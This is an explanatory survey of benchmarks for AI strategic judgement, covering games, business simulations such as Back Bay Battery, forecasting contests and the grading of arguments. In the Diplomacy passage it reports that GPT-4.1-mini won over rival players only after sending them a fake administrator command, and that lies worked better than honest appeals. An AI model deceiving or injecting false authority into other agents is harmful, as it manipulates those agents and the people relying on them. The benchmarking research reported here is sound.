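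The Werewolf result calls for some caution. Under the standard rules, the villagers won 73% of test games because one player could reveal a special role at once and another could protect that player every night. The researchers changed the rules until the villagers won 57%. They tested each version with Gemini 3 Pro Preview playing all eight parts, so they could have ended up with rules that suit Gemini models.

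BotzoneBench ranks Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 in the opposite order from Game Arena in both chess and poker. Several differences between the tests might explain this. BotzoneBench listed the legal chess moves, while Game Arena left models to work them out. BotzoneBench's poker matches lasted 20 hands, and the player with more chips at the end won, however small the lead. Gemini played cautiously in both tests. Caution may help a model finish ahead of a simple program after 20 hands but work poorly for winning chips from other language models over thousands of hands. Game Arena's poker ranking is based on far more play, but neither ranking measures general skill at poker, let alone strategic reasoning.

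### Diplomacy and war games

In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power in the years before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so any promise may be a lie. The first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that lets an ordinary language model play the full game. Each model tested plays 20 games as France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. It earns points for surviving, holding supply centres and winning early.

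Larger models generally scored higher, with o3 and Kimi-K2 at the top, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. With negotiation, o3 led Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. When the researchers removed negotiation, the lead grew to 3.1 points. They suggest that good relations with its neighbours may have made o3 reluctant to take their territory.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected the results. Models tended to leave their armies in place, so Duffy and colleagues wrote prompts that pressed them to attack. With the most aggressive version, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten. The main comparison used plain prompts for every model, so it shows how models play with little guidance rather than how well they could play.

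Success at negotiation also depends on how gullible the opponents are. In a separate experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all played by the small model Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked far better than appeals to reason or fairness. GPT-4.1-mini hardly changed any allegiances until it sent the other players a fake administrator command to obey.

War games put more weight on position and timing. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the STAR benchmark, in which two models command identical forces on a map they can only partly see. With unlimited time to think, models that reason at length did best. Kimi-K2-Thinking won all its matches, while Kimi-K2-Instruct, a version without the long reasoning, won 14%. When the game ran in real time, slow reasoning became a handicap and faster models often won. The untimed results are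 more relevant to the owner of the lighting firm, who can wait an hour for advice.

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the parts of war-gaming separately, with questions drawn from a database of more than 400,000 recorded battles. On questions about reading the battlefield, human volunteers scored 79.9 out of 100 and the best of four models scored 58.2. The gap was widest in assessing the overall situation, where people scored 85.9 and the best model scored 37.5. Those models are now old, and some of their errors may have come from misreading the images in the questions.

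### How far results in games carry over to advice

A game specifies much of what the owner would have to work out for herself. A poker player knows what each chip is worth, but the owner has to decide how much a likely profit matters compared with a small chance of closing the firm, and she can only guess what a rival would gain by copying her light.

Games also come with the problem already framed. A chess player chooses among legal moves and doesn't have to consider whether to play a different game. The owner asked only whether to fund the radar light, not whether to run a trial first. An adviser would also have to notice that her decision was a contest with a rival, because she didn't describe it that way. The benchmark KWBench found that models know game-theoretic concepts but fail to apply them unprompted.

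A model may also repeat good moves from its training data without working them out, since books and websites are full of chess games and poker strategy. In Game Arena's ordinary chess games, all the models favoured the Sicilian Defence as an opening. Weak models attempted few illegal moves early on but many more later, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute partly to memorised openings. They therefore ran a second tournament in which each game began from one of 20 popular openings. The ranking hardly changed, so the strongest models were not simply relying on one familiar line of play.

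Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, altered three popular kinds of game, let models revise their strategy after each round, and recorded whether the revisions helped. The most successful model, o3-mini, won 74.7% of its matches. It revised less often than any other model, and 79% of its revisions led to a better result. Models that overspent their budgets won far less often (a correlation of −0.95), but this finding is less striking because a model that broke the rules automatically lost the match.

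Defenders of games reply that opponents expose failures that a list of questions would miss, and Game Arena's poker results support them. When first to act, GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands and GPT-5.2 with 92%, so the two might have scored about the same on a quiz about which hands to open with. Over whole games, GPT-5 mini lost 95 big blinds per 100 hands while GPT-5.2 won 47, because they handled the later decisions differently. In chess, too, the models were about level after the opening, and the gap between them grew in the middle of the game, when they could no longer rely on memorised moves. Advice can fail in the same way if the first step is sensible but the adviser cannot cope with what a competitor does next.

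A bad loss in a game may therefore be more informative than a win. If a model loses track of its budget even when it has been given the rules, it may well do the same when working from an owner's scattered notes. A model that wins has shown that it can choose well after someone else has set out the aims, options and payoffs. But even a loss is weak evidence about a very different task, since Claude Opus 4.5 came eighth in chess but fourth in both poker and Werewolf.

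None of these studies checked whether the models that play best also give the best advice. Duffy and colleagues came closest. They found a correlation of 0.65 between models' Diplomacy scores and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote for whichever of two answers they prefer. But those votes don't measure whether the answers are sound.

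## How do models perform in business simulations?

A business simulation is a game about running a company. The player reads reports, sets prices and budgets, sees the year's results and decides again, while a program calculates how customers and costs respond. The program also keeps score, as in chess or poker, but the player, like the owner of the lighting firm, must invest money years before it pays off and weigh several aims against each other.

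### Eight years at a battery company

Allen and McDonald tested 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation widely used in strategy courses. The player manages a fictional battery maker for eight years. At the start, about 80% of its revenue comes from an established type of battery and 20% from supercapacitors, a newer technology that few customers want yet. Each year, the player chooses 14 numbers: for each technology, a sales forecast, a price and the research spending on each of five kinds of improvement.

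By design, foreign competitors push down the price of the established battery around the fourth year, and even a good manager can only soften the loss. Research on supercapacitors takes several years to affect sales, and one year's spending almost never pays off, but sales can grow very fast once the technology passes a key threshold. The budget can't cover everything. A player who spreads it thinly makes little progress anywhere, and one who moves to supercapacitors too early loses the profits that pay for the research.

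A company that ignores supercapacitors and makes its established battery more cheaply can earn high profits over the eight years, but it usually ends up weaker than it began. The best results usually come from protecting the battery business while investing in supercapacitors early, steadily and in modest amounts.

The company can also fire the player, which ends the run. In the version that MBA classes use, this happens if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, if they stay more than 20% short for more than three years, or if the company makes a loss three years in a row. Research spending is limited to 3% of the revenue the forecast implies, so a higher forecast allows more research spending but raises the risk of being fired.

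Public teaching materials for Back Bay Battery explain how to win, and they may be in a model's training data. Researchers call it contamination when training data includes a test or its solution. To guard against it, Allen and McDonald rewrote the background briefing and changed the names before testing any model. The company became EnergyCo, and the supercapacitor became the Quantum Storage Cell. As a check, they asked six models how to win Back Bay Battery, and four gave detailed descriptions that matched the teaching materials. When they asked the same models about the EnergyCo simulation, none gave useful advice.

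This check shows that the new name alone doesn't lead models to the old solution. A model might still recognise the case from its structure after reading the full briefing and several years of figures. Allen and McDonald accept that no disguise is perfect, but they expect any leak to affect the level of scores more than the differences between models. This expectation is less certain if only some of the models know the original case, as the six models' answers suggest.

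### Why later models scored lower

For comparison, Allen and McDonald used the first attempts of 249 second-year MBA students at a leading American university, from five of the years between 2018 and 2025. The student average is a rough reference point. The students' course covered the tension between old and new businesses, which probably helped them. They also worked unsupervised, and some of the later ones may have used ChatGPT despite instructions not to.

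Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the student average. The trend then reversed, and GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the student average. So did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which Allen and McDonald tested in December 2025. The 13 open-source models generally did worse than the proprietary ones.

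The later models tended to make good profits but invested little in supercapacitors, so they finished with low revenue, especially from the new technology. GPT-5, for example, proposed pausing all supercapacitor research because of long lead times and poor fit with current demand. These models also tended to lose the job sooner, so they missed years of revenue.

A model's age does not fully explain the lower scores. Allen and McDonald tested versions of o3 and o4-mini with the same April 2025 date, yet o4-mini came second and o3 scored below the students. The difference between large reasoning models and lighter ones may matter more than age.

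Allen and McDonald also ran a basic version of the simulation in which the company can't fire the player. GPT-5 and o3 again made high profits and sold little of the new technology, so the firing rule had not caused that pattern. But GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, rose to first place, and o3-mini did noticeably worse. In the standard version, o3-mini had often set cautious prices, which helped it keep the job, and had invested very little in supercapacitors. The top score in the standard version therefore depended heavily on avoiding dismissal. GPT-5.2's result also shows that not every recent model neglects the future.

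### What the composite score rewards

The ranking depends on a composite score with three parts: total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from supercapacitors. Allen and McDonald leave the third part out of total revenue so that it doesn't count twice. They rescale each part so that the worst run scores 0 and the best scores 1:

(result − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result)

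If profits ranged from $20 million to $120 million, a run that made $70 million would score 0.5 for profit. The composite is the average of the three rescaled results.

Suppose run A scores 0.9 for profit, 0.5 for revenue and 0.1 for new-technology revenue, while run B scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, B wins by 0.63 to 0.50. If profit has a weight of 0.70 and the other two have 0.15 each, A wins by 0.72 to about 0.62. As long as the other two have equal weights, A wins whenever profit's weight is above about 0.54.

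Nothing in the simulation determines the right weights. Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the score is sensitive to them and advise reading it alongside the three separate results, but they report no rankings with other weights. Equal weights also favour growth more than they appear to, because a run that did well in the new supercapacitor business tended to score well on two of the three parts. Across the models' runs, final-year supercapacitor revenue had a correlation of 0.76 with total revenue but only 0.20 with profit.

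A more basic objection is that nobody tells the player what to maximise. In the standard instructions, Allen and McDonald only asked each model to make the coming year's strategic decisions. A model that chose profit may have made a reasonable guess about what the owners wanted. An adviser might make the same choice if the owner of the lighting firm planned to sell it next year. The simulation's designers wanted to teach managers not to neglect a new technology, and that technology's revenue makes up a third of the score's weight, so the score partly measures whether the player has followed the lesson.

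Allen and McDonald reply that real strategy has no single measure of success either, and that the students also had to choose their own priorities. To test the objection, they told the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while staying profitable in existing markets. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still scored below the lighter models that had received the original instructions, so misreading the aim can't explain the whole gap.

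The same test also weakens the claim that later models are worse strategists. With the new instructions, o3-mini and similar models overspent on supercapacitors, lost their core profits and were out of the job much earlier. The average score fell, but newer models now tended to do better than older ones. Allen and McDonald suggest that recent models follow instructions more literally, which can hurt their performance when the instructions don't specify the goal.

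The same decisions in the simulation also always produce the same results, which removes the luck that makes a single product launch weak evidence about an adviser. But supercapacitors can always succeed if the player backs them the right way, whereas in real markets many promising technologies fail whatever their backers do, and a cautious manager is sometimes right. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the player weighed the evidence well or would back any new technology.

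### Interviews, inventories and staffing plans

*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, September 2026) tests other kinds of business decision. The benchmark combines ordinary questions about finance and accounting with three interactive tasks.

The first imitates the case interviews that consulting firms use to choose recruits, and contains 423 cases. In each, the model reads a short description of a client's problem, questions an interviewer played by another language model, and then makes a recommendation. The interviewer reveals further facts only when the model asks relevant questions. An AI judge reads the conversation and the written case, including its solution, and gives marks out of 10 for structure, quantitative reasoning, business sense and communication. Unlike Back Bay Battery, this task tests whether an adviser asks for missing information.

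The second task is the Beer Game, a classic exercise in managing a supply chain. The model runs a shop for 25 rounds and decides how much stock to order. Early on, weekly demand jumps from 100 units to 400. Orders take a week to reach the supplier, and deliveries take two more. The score is the total cost, where each unit in stock costs 0.5 per round and each unit owed to customers costs 1. A player who orders too little builds up a backlog, and one who panics and orders too much may receive the excess after the shortage has passed.

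In the third, the Enterprise Digital Twin, the model plans for a firm that sells professional services. It chooses how many consultants to keep, how much risk to take, which projects to accept and when to schedule them. A program then runs the whole plan, and the score is accumulated earnings. The model can't change the plan while it runs, so the task tests planning but not the ability to respond to bad news.

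Yang and colleagues tested four models with several working methods. In the simplest, the model reasons step by step. In others, it criticises its own answer, consults a memory of earlier attempts or debates with copies of itself. Each cell below gives the result with step-by-step reasoning, followed by the best result with any method.

| Model | Consulting interview (out of 10) | Beer Game cost (thousands, lower is better) | Digital Twin earnings (millions) |
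|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.12 / 8.28 | 25.4 / 19.4 | 5.82 / 6.76 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.15 / 8.08 | 53.6 / 30.9 | 7.77 / 8.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.06 / 8.10 | 46.7 / 29.9 | 6.65 / 6.65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.20 / 7.68 | 21.2 / 19.9 | 7.65 / 7.70 |

The second figures somewhat overstate the models' performance, because each is the best of seven or nine attempts. GPT-4.1 earned between 2.9 million and 8.16 million in the Digital Twin, depending on the method. In the Beer Game, a cooperative discussion between copies of the same model led to DeepSeek-V3's lowest cost but GPT-4.1's highest. The scores therefore measure a model together with a method, and a business that uses the same model differently may get quite different results.

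Newer models were not reliably better. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered more finance and accounting questions correctly than DeepSeek-V3 in most categories, but it scored about the same in the interviews and ran up almost twice the cost in the Beer Game. Similarly, Allen and McDonald found that, up to a point, models that did better on a test of graduate-level science also did better at Back Bay Battery, but among the latest models, those with higher science scores did worse. A buyer therefore can't safely assume that a model with high exam scores will make good business decisions.

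The interview scores need more caution than the other two because they depend on how a conversation reads. With step-by-step reasoning, all four models got their highest marks for communication and their lowest for quantitative reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that, across 500 transcripts, the AI judge's overall scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the average of three human graders. In a smaller check, people gave lower marks than the judge, especially for quantitative reasoning and communication. The 0.89 correlation shows that the judge can stand in for human graders, but not that clients would have done well to follow the recommendations.

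The Beer Game and Digital Twin results also don't show how the models compare with managers, because Yang and colleagues give no human scores for either. The only proprietary model they tested was GPT-4.1, so their results are weak evidence of how the leading commercial systems of 2026 would perform.

### Can a language model do strategy at all?

Some strategy scholars think that better scores would not show that language models can do strategy, because the models lack something that strategy requires. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven positions. It appeared in *Strategy Science*, the journal that also published the Back Bay Battery study.

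Teppo Felin argues that AI cannot do strategy. A language model learns patterns from existing text, whereas a strategist needs a theory of why something that does not yet exist would create value. Felin and Matthias Holweg imagine a model trained on all the scientific text available in 1633, when Galileo was defending the view that the Earth goes round the sun. Most of that text rejected this view, so the model would have classified it as false. Felin also objects that models learn what holds on average across many cases, while a firm often gains an advantage from a belief that most others reject. He cites venture capitalists who, after adopting data-driven tools, backed more companies that resembled past successes and fewer of the unusual ones that became major hits.

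*Mean Articulation Machines*, an article in the same special issue, reaches a similar conclusion about breakthroughs but is more positive about ordinary work. It argues that language models tend to produce ideas that are common in their training data. They should therefore do well on tasks that depend on widely published knowledge, such as explaining a standard strategic framework, and badly on tasks that call for a rare or new idea.

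Felipe Csaszar replies that people, too, learn only from the past. He imagines a system in which language models propose strategies, criticise them and simulate how competitors and customers would react, rather than a chief executive asking a chatbot for the firm's next move. Chess programs find excellent moves by searching through huge numbers of positions and roughly judging each one, and he thinks a system could search through millions of business models in a similar way.

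To improve, such a system would need a clear signal of which strategies are better. Csaszar therefore wants strategy scholars to make answers in their field easier to check. He proposes prediction tasks, such as forecasting the results of product launches, along with expert comparisons of plans and tests of abilities such as causal reasoning. Jessica Hullman sees a limit to this approach. Past results may provide enough reliable examples to learn from for routine decisions such as marketing campaigns, but it is unclear what the correct examples would be for large decisions that depend on innovation. The analogy with chess has the same weakness, since a chess program can compute exactly what position each move will produce, while nobody has comparable rules for a market.

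Karim Lakhani objects to the standard that the sceptics apply. He says that executives rarely reason from a pure causal theory and that most innovation recombines existing knowledge. Even the Wright brothers built on thirty years of aviation research. He would compare AI with fallible human experts, in tournaments where people alone, people with AI and eventually AI alone work on the same strategic problems. Allen and McDonald's comparison with MBA students roughly covers part of this proposal.

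Several models beat the student average in a simulation based on a disguised case, which is evidence against the view that language models can't manage a series of linked decisions in an unfamiliar business. Allen and McDonald see this result as a challenge to the sceptics, but they also suggest that the later models' preference for the core business may fit the criticism that AI is backward-looking.

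Neither result tests Felin's main claim. The player chooses 14 numbers and never has to invent a product or a new theory of the market. The winning approach, investing in a new technology before the old one declines, is a standard business school lesson, so a model that only repeated common ideas could succeed by applying it. A model that rejected this approach might have been too attached to the past, or it might have assumed that the owners wanted profit.

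Mari Sako's objection also remains largely untested. She argues that strategy begins with deciding what the problem is, whereas an exam supplies the problem. Chess and Back Bay Battery supply it too. The interviews in EnterpriseBench test a little more, because the model has to find the relevant facts, but the client has still named the problem.

Back Bay Battery supports part of Csaszar's case, since it shows that researchers can give strategic decisions a repeatable score. But someone must first decide how much profit and growth matter, and a model trained on the score would learn those priorities too. It might learn only that supercapacitors succeed. Allen and McDonald recommend building future simulations with randomly varied conditions, which would make a memorised solution less useful. If the new technology failed under some of those conditions, a model would have to recognise when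 not to invest.

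## Can forecasts test judgement?

Forecasts are the cleanest way to score judgement under uncertainty. The designers of Back Bay Battery decided in advance that the new technology could succeed, but nobody chooses the outcome of a real event. Anyone can compare the probability a system gave with what happened, without judging how well the system argued. If the event hasn't happened when the system makes its forecast, the result can't be in its training data. One system can also answer hundreds of questions, so good and bad luck largely cancel out.

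### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Researchers average the scores over many questions.

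Suppose an adviser believes that the radar light has a chance q of succeeding, but tells the owner p. The adviser's expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The adviser can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q. An adviser who believes an event is 70% likely therefore expects to score 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 90% and 0.30 by saying 100%. Some other scoring rules can reward exaggeration. If the score were the absolute difference instead of its square, the same adviser would expect 0.42 from an honest answer and a better score, 0.30, from claiming certainty.

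### Thirty ventures before the money came in

Csaszar, who wants to test AI on predictions such as the results of product launches, has run a similar test. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps fund proposed products. The projects began after the training data of all 19 models ended and were still raising money when the researchers collected the predictions, between 31 October and 2 November 2025. The researchers put the predictions in a public archive before the results were known.

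Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the project's name, the platform and the money raised so far. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, to allow for any preference for the project it read about first. In each of these 870 comparisons, the model analysed the two projects and chose the one it predicted would raise more. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by their number of wins.

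The researchers recruited the 346 managers online, and all had experience evaluating business options. Each manager compared only three pairs of projects, and the researchers pooled the answers into one ranking, so the study does not show how well any single manager predicts. Three investors with MBA training and backgrounds in fields such as venture capital and investment banking each ranked all 30 projects. They worked from paper, on camera and without AI.

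To score a ranking, Csaszar and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of projects and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0.

| Ranking | Rank correlation | Pairs ordered correctly | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
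| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The share of pairs is easier to interpret. Given two of the projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro put the more successful one first about four times in five, where guessing would be right half the time. (The paper's introduction gives the best investor roughly 60%, but its results give 67%.)

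The last column compares the money raised by an evaluator's five favourites with the money raised by the five most successful projects. The managers did well on this measure despite their poor ranking overall. But two projects raised over $400,000 each, and together they made up 78% of the top five's total, so the column mostly shows which evaluators had both among their favourites.

Gemini's lead over the managers is statistically clear, but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to represent the profession. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, and the top scorer among that many has usually had some luck, so the researchers repeated the test on 26 new projects with only the models. Gemini's correlation fell to about 0.63, and GPT-5 reached about 0.69 when set to reason at length, so luck can't explain most of the result. The two Claude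 models ranked near the bottom among the models, so not every leading model did well.

The test also covers less than an investment decision does. Money raised on Kickstarter doesn't show whether a firm later delivered its product or made a profit. A model could also rank all 30 projects correctly and still be wrong about whether the best one deserved $100,000.

### What agreement with experts is worth

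Other researchers have used experts' opinions as the standard, so they don't have to wait for results. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' rankings of business models with those of human experts. One study used 60 business models generated by AI, and another used 60 that people had submitted to a competition. The language models' individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations tended to resemble the experts'.

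The value of that resemblance depends on how well the experts predict. A model that exactly copied the best investor's ranking of the Kickstarter projects would also have a correlation of 0.45 with the results. If its ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with the investor's, which most people would call close agreement, its correlation with the results could be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.90. Csaszar and colleagues found correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.58 between the investors' rankings and those of the models that predicted best, so a test of agreement would have given those models lower scores.

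Combining evaluations reduces random variation but leaves any error they share. If every pair of n evaluations has a correlation of r, together they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten evaluations are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

The experts in Doshi and colleagues' study may have been better at predicting than the three investors, but a measure of agreement can't show whether they were. Agreement is more useful in fields that meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, where experts have had quick, clear feedback on their judgements.

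### How current systems compare with people

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests predictions of events that have not yet happened, with new questions added every two weeks. Some questions are about data such as share prices, while others come from prediction markets and similar platforms and often concern one-off events. The institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

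By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, however, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions later. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that this compares improving systems with human forecasts from two years ago. The institute accepts that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

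Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters receive the market's own price with each question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked ForecastBench's 527 forecasters in August and found none that reliably beat that price, after allowing for the number of tests. A system can therefore score well by copying the market price, which the owner's adviser doesn't have for the radar light.

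Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus reports that the bots' combined forecasts finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals', with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier, they had been 20 points behind. However, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

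The bots have done well since then. In one Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, an AI system came third, behind two people, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems, lists a bot called laertes as the leader of the summer 2026 Cup. A Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly influences who wins.

### Forecasting the past from a frozen archive

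Tournaments take months to produce results, and nobody can repeat them exactly because the web keeps changing. Researchers can get faster results through pastcasting, which means asking about events that are already over and hiding everything published since. Limiting a search engine to older pages doesn't reliably hide newer information. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) warns that search results may show newer extracts and that older pages may have content that changes over time, either of which can reveal the answer.

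Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2) uses a frozen archive instead. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch describe how the company built it. The benchmark has 1,417 questions from October 2025 about events up to the end of that year. The company saved an average of about 10,100 web pages per question, and models can search and read only those pages, so they can't look up what happened.

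An archive can't prevent a model from remembering what it learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, seemed to know some of the results, so the researchers have to keep writing new questions. A model also can't find useful evidence that nobody saved. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tries to reduce that problem with a news archive collected independently of the questions and web pages screened by date.

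Because the evidence is fixed, researchers can separate skill at finding it from skill at judging it. Liptay and colleagues first let each model do its own research in the archive, then gave all the models the same research summaries and did not let them search.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Own research | Same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
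| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus 4.6 had a clear lead when it did its own research, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first when all the models had the same evidence. Opus's lead therefore seems to come more from better research than from better judgement. An owner who wants an adviser to study the market might choose Opus, while one who already has all the facts might do better with Gemini.

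The formula for the expected score helps to interpret these seemingly small differences. A forecaster whose probabilities are all 10 percentage points away from the best available estimates loses 0.1², or 0.01, per question. Grok 4.20 Beta was the best calibrated of the four when the models did their own research, but also the least accurate. The adviser who says "40%" about every product similarly combines good calibration with poor accuracy.

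FutureSearch has since released BTF-3, which has 2,386 questions, some with numerical answers. On its combined score, where lower is again better, FutureSearch's own system scored 0.116 between June and August 2026, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 0.120, Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.132 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.135. The Claude models ran at a very high reasoning setting and Astra at a low one, so the comparison is not quite even. Opus 5's training data also extended to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions. FutureSearch found no sign that the model had learned the results in training, but could not rule out that more recent background knowledge helped it. FutureSearch also has an interest in its own system ranking first. Its best entry on ForecastBench, which it doesn't run, ranked 19th of 506.

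An archive also makes process scoring easier, because graders can see what a model read before it made a forecast. Liptay and colleagues selected 130 of Opus 4.6's weakest forecasts for expert forecasters to examine. They chose some because the results went against the forecasts, and others because a more accurate system, which did not know the results either, had done much better. The second group helped guard against hindsight bias. The experts found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24 of the 130.

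One question was whether a Nigerian university union would call a new national strike of at least a week. The union had begun a two-week warning strike, and its president said that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". Opus gave a new strike a 72% chance. The more accurate system gave it 30%, because talks had progressed on five of the union's seven demands and the union usually allowed the government some time after a warning strike. The union did not call a new strike. Opus had treated a bargaining threat as a commitment. An adviser could make the same mistake about a rival that announces its own radar light.

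### What would have happened otherwise

Even an excellent forecaster may not be a good adviser. The owner needs to know what would follow if she launched the light, ran a trial first or did neither, and she will see the result of only one. If she launches and the light fails, nobody will find out how much a trial would have saved her. If she rejects it, no one can score a forecast of its sales.

A conditional forecast states the chance of a result if someone takes a particular action. BTF-2 has no such questions, but Liptay and colleagues suggest adding some because they may be more useful for strategic decisions. Graders can score only the forecasts whose condition comes true. An accurate conditional forecast can also be the wrong number to base a decision on. Suppose early orders for the light are equally likely to be strong or weak, and that it would succeed 90% of the time after strong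 orders and 50% after weak ones. If the owner commits now to launching it whatever the orders, its chance of success is 70%. But if forecasters know she will launch only after strong orders, the correct answer to "Will the light succeed if she launches it?" is 90%. The answer is 20 points higher because a launch would show that orders were strong, not because launching would improve the light's chances.

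The forecast may also affect which result anyone observes, and then the Brier score no longer rewards honesty. Suppose the adviser thinks the radar light has a 70% chance of success and a solar helmet lamp has 5%, and the owner will fund whichever gets the higher forecast. If the adviser reports both forecasts honestly, the owner funds the radar light and the adviser expects a Brier score of 0.21. If the adviser instead gives the radar light 1%, the owner funds the lamp, which will probably fail, and the adviser expects a lower, and therefore better, score of about 0.05.

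Leaving part of the choice to chance removes both problems. Suppose the owner funds the product with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other one the rest of the time, and a grader divides each score by that product's chance of being funded. Each product then counts equally on average, whichever the adviser favours. The honest adviser expects a total of about 0.26, and the dishonest one about 0.73. A random choice also gives no information about early orders.

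But the owner would have to accept a one in ten chance of funding the lamp. If the lamp costs and pays the same as the radar light, she would expect to lose $90,000 on it instead of gaining $40,000, so the random choice would cost her an average of $13,000. Randomisation is better suited to small, repeated decisions, such as which of two prices to show visitors to her website. Even then, she would learn which price works better on average, not what a particular customer would have done at the other price.

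Most forecasting tests also favour questions that resolve soon. The Kickstarter projects closed within a month of the predictions, and the questions in BTF-2 covered about eleven weeks, but the radar light's first full season of sales may be a year and a half away. Short deadlines reward forecasters who expect little to change, and Metaculus reminds its own bots in their standard instructions that the world usually changes slowly. FutureSearch found that most of Opus 5's largest gains over other models came from correctly doubting that something would happen by a deadline. That habit would help the owner to judge whether her supplier will deliver the radar chips on time. It would help her less in judging whether cyclists will still want a separate radar light in five years. For a question like that, a grader could check now only whether an adviser's probabilities are logically consistent,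 and would need the results of many such forecasts to tell skill from luck.

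## How can judgement be scored when no outcome will settle the question?

In five years, sales will show whether cyclists still want a separate radar light. But the owner of the lighting firm may also face questions that no later event can answer. Suppose two companies offer to buy the firm. One would pay $100,000 more but close the workshop, while the other would keep the staff. She asks an AI system whether she owes it to her employees to take the lower offer. She may later find out who kept their jobs, but that won't show whether she had a duty to protect them.

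Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody can realistically check its answer and there is no widely accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by considering and debating arguments. Most questions in philosophy are conceptual. The Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is not, because mathematicians agree that a proof would settle it. Their data announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, also includes forecasts of the far future, whose results would come too late to help anyone choose an adviser.

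### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

A grader can't mark a model's conclusion right or wrong without knowing the answer. Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 ethical dilemmas, avoids this problem by recording which side a model takes. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that would break a moral duty, and that Grok 4.2 was the most inclined of the leading models to judge actions by their results. These findings describe the models' values but don't show which model reasons better.

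Cooper and colleagues grade arguments instead. They claim that people agree more about an argument's merit than about the conclusion, especially when they see the argument next to the claims it is meant to answer. Their example is utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. One critic objects that people's moral intuitions seem to depend on more than consequences, for instance when someone could kill one person to save several. Another objects that the theory breaks down if the amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the first objection is more central, and that the second hardly matters if the defender was discussing only finite cases.

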